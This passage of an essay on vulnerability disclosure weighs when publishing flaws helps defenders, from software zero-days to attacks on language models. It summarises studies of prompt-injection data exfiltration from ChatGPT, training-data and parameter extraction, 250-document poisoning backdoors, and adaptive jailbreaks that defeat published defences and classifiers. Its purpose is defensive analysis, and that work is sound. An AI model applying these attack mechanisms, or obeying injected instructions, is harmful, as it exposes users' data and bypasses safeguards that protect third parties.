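The figures above are of little use for studying flaws that criminals exploit in secret. Bilge and Dumitras, then researchers at the antivirus company Symantec, looked for these zero-day attacks, which exploit a flaw before its public disclosure. Symantec had records of the programs that consenting customers had downloaded on 11 million Windows computers since February 2008. The researchers identified malicious files that exploited publicly known flaws, then searched the download records for those files. If a file had appeared on a computer before the flaw was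 public, they had found a zero-day attack.

"Before We Knew It" identified 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before the flaws were publicly disclosed, 11 of which were not previously known to have been used in this way. The attacks lasted between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure, with an average of 312 days. For 15 of the 18 flaws, the attacks hit fewer than 1,000 computers in the data. But the Conficker worm infected about 370,000 machines over more than two months before anyone detected it.

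The method missed 24 zero-day flaws that Symantec's analysts had separately listed for the same period, including some that attackers exploited through websites or in documents, or used against only a few organisations. Bilge and Dumitras (2013), in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, also caution that the durations are best read as minimums, since the records went back only to 2008.

One study of flaws that attackers were already exploiting found that attacks rose by between 2 and 100,000 times after disclosure. Supporters of secrecy can point to that range, which overstates the effect of publication. The researchers counted downloads of the malicious files before disclosure but detections by antivirus software afterwards, so the two counts aren't directly comparable. The study also covered only flaws for which attackers already had working exploits, and criminals would take longer to use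 a flaw that nobody has exploited.

Publishing a flaw seems to change who is harmed. Before disclosure, a few skilled attackers use the flaw against chosen targets. Afterwards, many less skilled attackers use it against anyone who hasn't patched. A company that holds valuable secrets may therefore benefit from publication even if ordinary users are worse off for several months.

The effect of publishing a flaw also depends on what is published. According to Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7*, an industry report, attackers exploited flaws with public exploit code nearly 15 times as much as flaws without it, and against six times as many organisations. When someone released the code before a patch existed, exploitation began 98 days earlier on average. Help Net Security's *When exploit code precedes a patch, attackers gain a massive head start* reports that code came out before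 the patch about a third of the time. Part of the 15-fold difference must arise because people write exploit code for the most useful flaws, which attackers would have wanted anyway. This objection also applies to the 98-day difference, but less strongly.

### Would someone else have found it?

None of these studies can compare a published flaw with one that its finder never disclosed. That comparison requires knowing how likely criminals are to find the flaw on their own.

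Eric Rescorla, a security engineer, argued in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005) that the chance of criminals finding the same flaw could be too low to justify the effort of looking for it. In a simplified version of his argument, let S be the harm criminals do while only they know of a flaw, and D the harm they do after it becomes public, mostly to people who haven't installed the patch. If the finder discloses the flaw, the harm is D. If she keeps quiet, there is a chance r that criminals find it, use it secretly and eventually reveal it, which causes harm of S + D. The average harm from keeping quiet is therefore r × (S + D), so disclosure does less harm only if r is greater than D ÷ (S + D).

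If secret attacks and the attacks that follow disclosure do equal harm, disclosure reduces harm only when the chance of rediscovery exceeds 50%. If secret attacks do nine times as much harm, the threshold falls to 10%. A low rate of rediscovery therefore weakens the case for disclosure, because publishing a flaw that criminals would almost never have found creates a new danger in order to remove a very small one. A finder who has evidence of secret attacks should nearly always disclose, since the chance that attackers have found the flaw is then 100%.

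Rescorla considered a second possible benefit, that finding flaws leaves fewer to find. He looked at several operating systems and saw no clear decline in the rate at which people discovered new flaws. If the supply is practically endless, removing one flaw makes little difference to a criminal who can easily find another. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter did find a decline when they studied more than seven years of a single system, OpenBSD. They traced each flaw to the version in which it first appeared and found that 62% of the reported flaws were already there when their study period began. The rate at which people reported these old flaws fell over time.

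Ozment and Schechter's evidence is better than Rescorla's because they could separate old code from new. But OpenBSD's developers are unusually devoted to security, and most of its code stayed the same during the study. As Rescorla feared, a company that rewrites its product every year may add flaws as fast as researchers remove them. The old flaws also took a long time to find, with a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years.

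Two studies from 2017 estimated rediscovery directly and reached quite different figures. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart of the research organisation RAND studied a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits. They estimated that outsiders discover and disclose about 5.7% of such a collection in a year, and that an exploit and its flaw survive for 6.9 years on average. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris searched the records of more than 4,300 flaws in products such as Chrome, Firefox and Android for duplicate reports. They estimated that 15% to 20% of flaws have a second, independent finder within a year.

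The two teams measured different populations of flaws. The people who built RAND's collection wanted flaws that would last, so they had reason to prefer obscure ones. Herr and colleagues studied popular products that many people search at the same time, often with similar tools and for a cash reward, so two people are more likely to find the same flaw. RAND also counted a flaw as rediscovered only when it became public. It could not count flaws that a foreign intelligence service had also found and kept secret, so the true rate must be at least somewhat higher. Duplicate reports can make the rate look too high when two supposedly independent finders have heard the same rumour.

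The rediscovery rate for Chrome flaws rose from 2% in 2009 to 19.1% in 2016, according to Naked Security, the Sophos security blog. The blog suggests that more people may be looking for flaws, or that they may have become better at finding them. It also notes that the data don't measure how often criminals rediscover flaws.

An annual rate understates r in Rescorla's calculation, because a flaw can stay in use for many years. If the rates stay constant, 5.7% a year amounts to about 25% over five years, and 15% a year to about 56%. So RAND's 5.7%, which people often cite as a reason for governments to keep flaws secret, supports secrecy mainly for short periods. In a coordinated disclosure, the flaw stays secret only during the embargo, and a few months of secrecy is much less risky than permanent secrecy.

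### Faster discovery and faster exploits

All these estimates come from a time when people did most of the searching. AI systems can now find flaws in real programs, which changes r. In *A summer of security* (2025), Google reported that its AI agent Big Sleep had found a flaw in SQLite, a database program built into a vast number of devices and applications, that was known only to attackers and at risk of being exploited. If that account is right, a defender's AI rediscovered a flaw that attackers were keeping secret, and an attacker's AI could also rediscover one that defenders were keeping secret.

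Anthropic applies something like a rediscovery test to its own Claude Fable 5. It wants the model to find only flaws that other widely available models can also find. Anthropic's reasoning is that if many models can find a flaw, attackers probably will too, so defenders benefit from finding it first. This seems sound, but other models can find more flaws with every release, so a flaw that was best kept quiet in January may need urgent disclosure by June.

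AI also makes patches more useful to attackers. In 2008, Brumley and colleagues showed in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation Is Possible* that a program could generate exploits for five Microsoft products from their patches alone. They warned that when a vendor releases a patch in stages, those who receive it first could attack those still waiting. Their techniques required specialist tools, but by 2025 language models could do similar work from public information. In *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025), a system of cooperating AI agents read public records of recent flaws, rebuilt the vulnerable software and produced working exploits for 428 of 841 flaws, at an average cost of $2.77 each.

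Those were laboratory demonstrations, mostly on open-source programs, and breaking into a defended network takes much more than a working exploit. But the 16 days that Arora and colleagues measured between a patch and the first attack are unlikely to remain typical when someone can try to turn every new patch into an exploit for a few dollars. Anthropic says it blocks Fable 5 from generating exploits automatically because exploits can be built from public reports and patches. It still agrees with the security community that responsible disclosure helps defenders more than attackers.

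Defenders can also use AI to find and fix flaws. In the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, the entrants' systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in real software and patched 43 of them without human help. Systems like these speed up writing patches, but the slow step is usually getting people to install them, and AI hasn't yet helped much with that.

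In July 2025 Google's Project Zero began a trial of a new disclosure policy. About a week after reporting a flaw, it announces which vendor and product are affected, when it made the report and when the 90-day deadline expires, but withholds the technical details. Google was mainly concerned about products built from other companies' components. A component's maker may fix a flaw while the companies that use the component don't know there is a fix to install. An early notice gives them time to prepare.

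Attackers also learn from the notice where to look. This mattered less when a team needed several months to search a large program, and it matters more if an attacker can have an AI system search the named product for the rest of the embargo. Herr, Schneier and Morris found that about 19% of Android flaws were already being rediscovered within 90 days. A 90-day embargo relies on no attacker finding the flaw during that time, which becomes less likely as searching gets faster. Shortening the embargo helps only if vendors can also patch faster, because otherwise the flaw becomes public before it is fixed.

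### When disclosure paid

Publishing software flaws has been worthwhile where the conditions Shevlane and Dafoe described were met, but the evidence shows that they are often only partly met.

Bilge and Dumitras cite an estimate that more than 10% of security patches contain faults of their own, which gives users a reason to wait before installing even a patch that removes the flaw. If a patch blocks only the published version of an attack, attackers have learned from the publication about a weakness that remains.

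Publishing a flaw reduces successful attacks only if owners patch quickly enough to offset any extra attempts. Suppose publication multiplies attempted attacks by M and owners patch a fraction θ of vulnerable machines. Successful attacks then change by a factor of M × (1 − θ). If attempts triple, successes fall by 40% when owners patch 80% of the machines, but rise by 50% when they patch only half. Successes stay level when the patched share is 1 − 1/M, which is two-thirds for a tripling and 93% for the 15-fold increase that Cyentia associates with public exploit code.

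Few products reach 93% quickly. Cyentia found that organisations took about 22 days to fix flaws in Google and Microsoft products, and more than 900 days to reach the same point with Linux or SAP, a maker of business software. Home users weren't much better off in the years Bilge and Dumitras studied, when a typical Windows user had to deal with 14 separate update systems. Publishing exploit code for a phone browser that updates itself overnight is therefore quite different from publishing it for factory software.

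**Likely rediscovery.** Rediscovery is least likely for flaws in obscure programs. When it is unlikely and the vendor is willing, it may be best to include the fix in an ordinary update and draw little attention to it. This is becoming less effective because attackers can use AI to check every update for fixed flaws, without needing an announcement.

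## Working out who is harmed and who can respond

When ordinary software has a vulnerability, the person at risk is usually the machine's owner, who can remove the risk by installing a patch. In AI attacks, the person harmed and the party who can fix the weakness often have no connection to each other. Someone who loses money to a fraud written by a jailbroken model may never have used that model, and the company that could fix it may suffer only embarrassment. A researcher deciding whether to publish should therefore start by identifying the attacker, the victim, whoever can fix the weakness, and anyone who could protect themselves if they knew about it.

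The table lists who is harmed and who can respond for the main classes of attack. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when it meets a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Attackers usually create one by poisoning training data. Glaze and Nightshade, two tools from the University of Chicago, slightly alter an artist's images so that image generators trained on them learn the wrong things. A watermark is a hidden signal that marks a text or picture as AI-generated.

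| Class of attack | Who attacks | Who suffers | Who can fix it | Who could protect themselves once told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak of a hosted model | The user | Usually a third party, such as the target of a fraud | The developer | Very few people, mainly businesses that build on the model |
| Prompt injection | Whoever wrote the material that the system reads | The user | The developer, or the business that built the product | The user and the user's employer |
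| Data poisoning and backdoors | Anyone who can place material in the training data | The model's users and its developer | The developer, by filtering data or retraining | Developers collecting data, and websites that supply it |
| Extraction of training data | The user | People whose details are in the data | The developer | Other developers, and organisations about to train on private records |
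| Extraction of model parameters | The user, perhaps a competitor | The developer | The developer | Other developers with similar services |
| Evasion of a recognition system | The person the system is meant to recognise | The system's operator and anyone it protects | The vendor | The operator, by adding human checks |
| Removal of safeguards from an open-weight model | Anyone with a copy | Usually a third party | Nobody, for copies already downloaded | Very few people |
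| Defeat of Glaze, Nightshade or a watermark | Someone who wants to copy an artist's work or disguise AI output | Artists, or people whom the output deceives | The toolmaker, for future work only | Artists with unpublished work, and anyone who relies on watermarks |

A private report is enough to reach whoever can fix a weakness. Publication could add to this by reaching the people in the last column and by putting pressure on the developer.

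### When the user is the attacker

If a criminal uses a jailbreak to write messages that imitate a bank, the people who receive them can't patch the model, and most won't know which model wrote them. After reading a headline about a chatbot's broken safeguards, all they can do is distrust messages from banks, which they already had reason to do. People at risk from a weapon can do even less. But would-be attackers can use a published jailbreak the same day. Publishing one therefore protects few people directly, and most of the benefit depends on how the developer responds.

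There are a few exceptions. A business that has built a customer service assistant on the model can add its own filters or change supplier. A teenager who bypasses a chatbot's safeguards to get advice on extreme dieting is both attacker and victim, and a warning might reach her parents.

When someone removes the safeguards from an open-weight model, the potential victims are just as powerless, and the developer can't help them. News of this is useful mainly to people who still have a decision to make, such as a developer about to release its next model or a government considering rules for such releases. They need to know how cheaply someone can remove the safeguards, but not how to do it. Their decisions may become more important because, according to researchers cited in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, China's embrace of open-weight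 models is closing its capability gap with the United States.

### When the user is the victim

A victim of prompt injection can disconnect accounts and change settings. One such setting in ChatGPT is Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes as an option for people who handle sensitive information. OpenAI first offered it to enterprise customers and extended it to personal accounts in June 2026. It turns off live web browsing, Agent Mode, file downloads and other features through which an assistant could send data out. According to OpenAI's support page, as reported in Mint's *Why OpenAI is disabling ChatGPT web access to fight prompt injection attacks*, the mode doesn't keep hidden instructions out of what ChatGPT reads, but it tries to stop the last stage of the attack, when the assistant would pass data to the attacker.

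Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, pointed out that the launch implied ChatGPT's default settings don't reliably protect users against a determined attempt to steal their data. A journalist or lawyer who reads that can turn the mode on. OpenAI's chief information security officer, whom Willison quotes, says the mode isn't meant for everyone but is worth the lost features for people at elevated risk.

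Researchers at the security company Check Point found that the part of ChatGPT that previews web pages could open pop-up windows outside the mode's restrictions, according to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*. An attacker had to lead the user to a malicious prompt, a shared conversation or a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that anyone can configure and share. The attacker could then steal messages, show a false login page or offer malware as an update. In a web browser, the user had to open the preview first, the Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Личные данные пользователей ChatGPT могли утекать даже без их участия*. The old desktop application, ChatGPT Classic, sent out messages without any click.

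Check Point reported its method to OpenAI, which removed the two permissions responsible on 18 September 2026. The researchers tested again and confirmed that the method no longer worked, according to Clubic's *Même avec son mode de verrouillage activé, ChatGPT laissait fuiter des conversations*. They published their findings on 5 November, seven weeks after the fix.

By then OpenAI had closed the hole for every user at once, so the details gave attackers little help and users had no patch to install. As a precaution, people who still use ChatGPT Classic could move to the new application before OpenAI closes the old one on 30 January 2027. The report was also useful to companies, which Check Point urged to examine the applications and connections around the model as well as the model itself. That advice seems right, though Check Point has an interest in giving it because it sells security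 products.

If OpenAI had ignored the report, Check Point could still have told users to avoid strangers' custom GPTs and the old desktop application without explaining how the pop-ups escaped. Researchers can often warn victims of prompt injection without giving attackers what they need, because victims usually need much less information. A similar warning wouldn't help the victims of a jailbreak, because they can't protect themselves by switching something off.

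OpenAI reportedly patched two other ChatGPT flaws before they became public. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel*, published on 30 March 2026, described how one malicious prompt could make ChatGPT leak a user's messages and files. OpenAI had patched the flaw on 20 February, according to TechRadar's *A hard truth for the AI era*. In 2025 the security firm Radware found a way to steal Gmail data through Deep Research, ChatGPT's research agent. Radware saw no sign that attackers had used the flaw, and OpenAI said it had patched it about two weeks before the press reported it, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Fixes Flaw That Left Gmail Data Vulnerable*.

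In September 2026 Check Point Research reported that one ChatGPT account could pass hidden commands to another. ETN's *ChatGPT:stä löytyi vakava tietoturva-aukko* describes a demonstration in which ChatGPT read a victim's Gmail for the attacker while the visible conversation continued normally. The victim's only clue was a small notice that ChatGPT had used Gmail. OpenAI has since withdrawn the internal service that made this possible. The potential damage depended on which services the user had connected, so someone who had disconnected an email account after reading about the earlier flaws had already reduced the risk.

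These cases probably make prompt injection look easier to handle than it is. They all concern one large company with its own security staff, though hundreds of smaller companies build assistants too. Security firms also like to publish stories that end with a fix.

### Which victims companies want to hear about

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. Of these, 96 had no channel for reporting flaws and only 48 mentioned AI flaws in their policies, so the paper's figures for particular attacks can describe only a minority of companies. Model extraction was in scope in 90% of cases, adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model) in 80%, prompt injection in 71% and jailbreaking in 27%.

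These figures roughly follow who is harmed. Companies are most willing to hear about attacks that steal from them, fairly willing to hear about attacks on their customers, and least willing to hear about attacks that harm strangers. They may also exclude jailbreaks because jailbreaks are hard to fix, or because a separate safety team handles them. Whatever the reason, people who want to report a jailbreak privately are less likely to find a channel that accepts it. This makes it harder to choose between publishing and reporting privately, because private reporting works worst for the attacks where publication helps victims least.

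### Stolen text and stolen parameters

Extraction attacks show how much it matters who the victim is, because the same researchers' methods can expose either a company or the public. Language models store some of their training text word for word. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of it an outsider could recover by questioning a model. ChatGPT at first seemed to reveal almost none. Under an older method, only 0.02% of its output matched long passages from the web. The researchers then found an unusual kind of prompt that made the model stop behaving like a chatbot and produce raw text.

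The researchers spent $200 in fees to recover more than 10,000 distinct pieces of training text, the longest over 4,000 characters. To make sure the model hadn't invented them, they searched nine terabytes of web text and counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens, the word fragments that models process. They also checked 15,000 outputs for personal information such as phone numbers and email addresses, and found that 16.9% contained real details the model had memorised.

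The victims here are the people whose details the model memorised. Many have probably never used ChatGPT. They can't tell that it holds their details, and taking down the original web page wouldn't remove those details from the model. They could do almost nothing in response to a public warning, and only OpenAI could act for them.

The harm was limited because the researchers could confirm only text that also appeared in public collections. Their method also couldn't target a particular person, because it produced whatever text the model happened to release. The same weakness would be much more serious in a model trained on medical records.

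Nasr and colleagues found the flaw on 11 July 2023, reported it to OpenAI on 30 August and published 90 days later. In early August, other people independently noticed the behaviour behind the attack, but they didn't realise that the strange text was training data. At least one of them posted about it on Twitter, so part of the attack was public before the embargo began. If the researchers had reported the flaw in July, OpenAI would have had seven more weeks to prepare before publication.

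Publication helped other developers most. Nasr and colleagues took 1,000 passages they knew ChatGPT had memorised and asked it, with ordinary prompts, to complete each one from its opening. It completed 3.5%, while a related OpenAI model without the chatbot training completed 75%. A company that tested only its finished chatbot could therefore wrongly conclude that it had memorised little private text. The researchers warned practitioners against training and deploying language models for privacy-sensitive uses without extreme safeguards, and a hospital planning such a system can act on that warning without knowing the attack prompt.

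When attackers extract a model's parameters, the victim is the company that owns the model. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. This layer is a grid **W** of *l* rows and *h* columns. The model computes a list *g* of *h* numbers from a prompt, then calculates **W** × *g* to get scores for *l* possible next tokens, where *l* is much larger than *h*.

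Every list of scores is therefore a mixture of the same *h* columns, whatever the prompt. If someone collects more than *h* lists, the extra ones can be calculated from the others, so the number of independent lists is *h*, the width of the model. On the public model Pythia-1.4B, this number stopped growing at about 2,048, the model's true width. Further calculation gives **W**, but with its columns mixed together in an unknown way.

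OpenAI gave permission for the experiment and confirmed the results, and the researchers then deleted the data. They also found the width of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo but didn't publish it, at OpenAI's request. They estimated that extracting the last layer would cost up to $2,000 for one version and $8,000 for the other, but didn't try it. They sent advance copies of the paper to every service that might be affected, and OpenAI and Google changed their services before publication to block the attack or make it more expensive. Most of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind and one worked at OpenAI, which probably made this cooperation easier than it would be for outsiders.

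Nearly every consideration favoured publishing. The victim was willing and able to fix the weakness itself, for all its customers at once. Attackers gained little, because Carlini and colleagues knew of no immediate practical use for the stolen layer and no obvious way to reach the layers behind it. Another team had discovered the same weakness at about the same time.

Some of the harm fell on customers. The simplest defence removes an option that has many harmless uses and lets them make certain words more or less likely. Publication may also encourage more research on stealing models, and Carlini and colleagues invited others to extend their attack. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) cites their result and studies efficient ways to copy simpler kinds of language model.

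Some people gained from the leak itself. By 2024 the largest companies had stopped saying how big their models were, and rivals, customers and academics all had reasons to want to know. OpenAI lost a trade secret, but a regulator who wanted to know more about these models might have welcomed the leak.

### Poisoned training data

Someone who poisons training data acts long before the damage occurs. Developers take much of their training text from the public web, where anyone who can edit a page can plant documents. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that attackers could tamper with up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. Ordinary users can do almost nothing about such an attack, because a model with a backdoor behaves normally until the trigger appears, but developers and the websites that supply their data can respond.

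Earlier work had measured poison as a share of the training data, which suggested that larger models were safer, since an attacker would need more documents to make up the same share of a larger dataset. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data, each designed to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

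The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

Souly and colleagues also poisoned fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers adjust a trained model, with a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. In a separate test, more training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor. The researchers didn't test whether backdoors planted in the web data survive the safety training that commercial models receive.

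These results are useful to attackers. An earlier experiment gave the attacker control of 0.1% of the training data. For the largest model in the new study, that would be roughly 155,000 documents of the same average length, so the study suggests that an attacker needs only about 1/600 as many documents as they might have thought.

Souly and colleagues considered this and published anyway. They said the attacks were already in the literature, they hadn't demonstrated a complete attack on a realistic model, and they were withholding code and data. They also argued that publishing favours defenders, because the attacker must choose the poisoned documents first and the defender can then inspect the data and the finished model.

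The last argument is only partly convincing. It holds for a single model whose data the attacker has already poisoned, since the attacker can't go back and change the documents. But developers keep training new models on new web text, so an attacker who reads the paper can prepare for the next one. The defender also has much more work to do, finding 250 documents in a collection equivalent to about 155 million documents. If the developer has released the model's parameters, inspecting them may reveal a backdoor, but nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded.

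Publishing was still probably right. Developers who believed that a large dataset would dilute any poison had no reason to look for small amounts of it, and only evidence could change that belief. The paper showed developers what to look for without giving attackers the materials. The study did not test whether backdoors survive safety training, and the case for publishing would be weaker if someone found an easy way to make them survive it.

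### Attackers with good reasons

The word "attacker" covers anyone who makes a system do something its operator doesn't want, though it suggests a criminal. Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020) made this point about facial recognition in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*. After DARPA announced a programme in 2019 to make AI systems impossible to deceive, they asked whom the systems were to be safe from, since the people trying to deceive them might be protesters in an authoritarian state.

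Some attacks on AI systems have desirable uses. A person who can work out whether a photograph was in a system's training data might learn that a company had used her face, which could help her bring a court case. Slightly altering a photograph of a protest before posting it can make the faces harder for software to identify. When a lender uses a secret model to decide on credit, extracting private features of that model may be one of the few ways to discover whether it discriminates by race or sex. In each case the operator would call the person an attacker, and a better defence would leave that person worse off.

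This can reverse the usual advice about disclosure. Suppose a researcher discovers that a cheap pattern printed on clothing defeats a facial recognition system used by an authoritarian government's police. If she reports it privately to the vendor, the vendor can fix the weakness before protesters learn they could have used it. Coordinated disclosure has the same result a few months later. Immediate publication would let protesters use the pattern, but the police would also learn that they need to replace the system. If she cares most about the protesters, she may do best to tell only organisations that support them.

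She also has to consider the people the system protects. Albert and colleagues acknowledge that software can't tell a masked protester from a masked bank robber. If an airport uses the same product to find wanted criminals, the secret that protects protesters may also protect a murderer. Protesters also might not gain for long. Albert and colleagues describe an imagined arms race in which a government responds to each trick with better software and eventually identifies people by their irises or the way they walk, which are harder to disguise than a face.

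They recommend that vendors refuse to strengthen systems against protesters where civil liberties are at risk, and refuse customers with poor human rights records. They also admit, citing experience with commercial spyware, that voluntary commitments have limited power against governments that abuse rights. A researcher who can't rely on a vendor's restraint should find out who its customers are before sending it a report.

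Like the protesters, artists who use Glaze or Nightshade alter images to mislead a machine. But the artists are the defenders, and the attacker may be an AI company or a person who wants to imitate their style. If a researcher finds a way to remove the protection, the toolmaker can release a stronger version, but it will protect only images that artists process afterwards. Anyone who has already downloaded the older images can still remove the protection from them.

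Whether publishing an attack helps or harms artists depends on how much of their work is already public. Suppose an artist has posted 200 images protected by a tool against AI copying and has 50 more to post. A warning that the protection fails lets her keep the 50 offline, but a published method for removing it exposes the 200. The researcher helps her most by telling the toolmaker everything and warning artists, without publishing the method. If the researcher said nothing, artists would keep posting work they believed was safe. If people who copy art already have an equivalent method, the 200 images are exposed anyway and publishing the details does less damage.

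Attacks on watermarks threaten those who rely on them, such as a newspaper that checks whether a photograph is real. A warning helps them even if nobody can repair the watermark, because they can stop treating a missing watermark as proof that a person made the picture. A working removal tool would help them very little more than the warning, but would help fraudsters a great deal.

Security staff are the most sympathetic users of jailbreaks. Someone defending a company's network may need a model to explain how a piece of malware works or to write an exploit to test that network, and the model may refuse because the request resembles a criminal's. If she uses a jailbreak to get that help, nobody is harmed. Researchers who publish such jailbreaks sometimes have people like her in mind, and counting only the harm from publication would leave out this benefit.

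Suppose that 1,000 people use a published jailbreak for computer security work. If 990 are defenders who each save $100 worth of time and 10 are criminals who each do an extra $20,000 of damage, the defenders gain $99,000 and the victims lose $200,000, so publication does more harm than good. If only four are criminals and the rest are defenders, the defenders gain $99,600 and the victims lose $80,000, so publication does slightly more good than harm. This comparison assumes that the defenders' savings can offset other people's losses, which many people would reject because the victims never agreed to bear those losses.

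Defenders also gain less from a published jailbreak if they can get the same help another way. A developer can check that someone works in security and relax the safeguards for that account. If it does this promptly, defenders gain almost nothing from the jailbreak, but criminals gain as much as before.

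## Judging whether the flaw can be fixed

The potential victims of a jailbreak rely on the developer for protection, so a researcher has to estimate how much of the weakness the developer could remove. This depends largely on whether she has found a single prompt, a way of writing prompts, or a program that keeps producing new ones.

### From one prompt to a method of search

Suppose a researcher finds a passage of text that makes a chatbot answer questions about explosives. If changing a few words stops it working, she has found one attack string. More often the passage works because of a general feature, such as a fictional setting. She has then found a family of prompts, because anyone who notices the feature can write hundreds of other passages that share it. The hardest flaws to fix come from search methods, usually automated procedures that keep altering an attack and testing it until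 a version gets past the safeguards. If the developer blocks every prompt the search has produced so far, the attacker can run the search again.

A researcher can get a rough idea of whether a flaw is limited to one prompt by rewording the prompt and changing its subject. If most of the new versions still work, the flaw extends well beyond the original prompt.

A developer can block one string with a text filter, which hardly affects other users. To block a family, it has to collect examples, retrain a classifier or the model on them, and check that the result doesn't refuse too many harmless requests. Against a search method, retraining helps less than making the search slow and easy to detect. The developer can look for suspicious patterns across thousands of requests and ban the accounts behind them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body to publish how long each developer takes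 to fix jailbreaks. Without such figures, the times in this table are rough estimates.

| What the researcher found | Main response | Likely time | Cost to harmless users | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attack string | Block that text | Hours | Almost none | Reworded versions |
| A family of prompts | Retrain a classifier or the model on examples | Days to weeks | Some extra refusals | Versions unlike the examples |
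| A search method | Monitor traffic across requests, ban accounts, redesign classifiers | Weeks to months, with further work afterwards | Few extra refusals, some mistaken bans | Patient attackers with many accounts |
| An attack on an open-weight model | Improve the next release | Never, for existing copies | None | Everything, on existing copies |

Monitoring also costs users some privacy, because the developer has to keep records of their conversations and sometimes read them.

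### Why a fix to a model is statistical

If a program crashes whenever someone enters a very long name, an engineer can add a line of code that rejects every overlong name, including ones nobody has tried. A language model has no equivalent fix, because retraining it on examples of an attack only makes it more likely to refuse prompts that resemble them. Nobody can list the prompts that will still work, so the developer can only test a sample and count how many succeed.

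The residual bypass rate, r, is the share of attempts that still succeed after a fix. If each attempt has the same independent chance of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. With r at 1%, someone who makes 10 attempts has about a 10% chance of success, and someone who makes 100 has about a 63% chance. Real attempts aren't independent, so the chance is higher for a skilled attacker who learns from each failure and lower for someone who pastes the same prompt repeatedly. But the formula shows why a classifier is much more useful if the developer also limits n by banning accounts after a few blocked requests.

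The developer can lower r by lowering the score at which its classifier blocks a request, but the classifier will then block more harmless requests too.

Some weaknesses in AI safeguards are ordinary software faults, which engineers can remove completely. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one from an early test of Anthropic's classifiers. An error in the surrounding software let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, which made it seem that one participant had found a universal jailbreak. A researcher who finds such a fault can treat it much like a flaw in a web browser.

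### Blocking a family from one example

In 2024 there was good reason to be optimistic about defending against families of jailbreak prompts. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Rapid Response* that developers learn to react quickly to new jailbreaks instead of trying to build a model that nobody can break. They gave their defences as few as one successful example of each of six known kinds of jailbreak. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations of each kind, and the researchers trained a classifier on these.

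Training the classifier on one example of each kind of attack, along with imitations of it, cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kinds by 99.6% and that of unseen, altered versions by 93.6%. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly. Attacks succeeded about 12% of the time on average without the imitations, and 1.3% of the time with all 1,000. Text filters that a language model wrote automatically also did well against attacks of the same kind, but did much worse against the altered versions.

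However, Peng and colleagues had prepared the altered versions in advance, so nobody was studying the new classifier to find a way round it, as a real attacker would. The researchers also recognised that a quick response is not enough where a single answer could do great harm. It is better suited to misuse that requires many exchanges, which gives the developer time to notice.

A year later, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations studied 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection and adapted their attacks to each one (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*). Most of the defences' inventors had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

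One of the 12 defences, Circuit Breakers, trains a model against existing attacks. The adapted attack succeeded every time on a standard set of harmful requests. A defence against prompt injection, also trained on known attacks, let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks but 96% of the adapted ones. Nasr and colleagues also tested four detectors, including Google's commercial product Model Armor. Attacks got past three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. In a competition with more than 500 participants, people defeated every defence they faced. On a selected subset of scenarios, they collectively succeeded in every one, while an automated search succeeded in 69%.

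These results are strong evidence against the original claims, but they don't mean that fixes are useless. Nasr and colleagues gave attackers a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. In some tests the attacker could also see the detector's confidence score, which commercial systems may hide. They tested each defence mainly by itself, whereas a company can combine several and ban users who repeatedly trigger them. They also accept that detectors stop some unsophisticated attackers.

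Their findings weaken the case that training on a few examples fixes the flaw permanently. It may still work as a temporary fix if the developer can retrain faster than attackers can adapt, but neither study measured this. A low attack success rate on known prompts is poor evidence about what a determined person could do after reading a researcher's paper.

### A year of Constitutional Classifiers

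Anthropic has published the most detailed record of one company repeatedly repairing its safeguards. Its Constitutional Classifiers check what users ask and what the model answers. To train them, Anthropic writes a list of permitted and forbidden content, which it calls a constitution, and has a language model generate examples from it. If a new danger appears, staff can amend the list and generate new examples.

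For the first large test, Anthropic invited 405 people to take part in red-teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more. None got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give, but the prototype also refused many harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version, which raised the share of Claude's ordinary traffic that was refused by 0.38 percentage points and increased computing costs by 23.7%.

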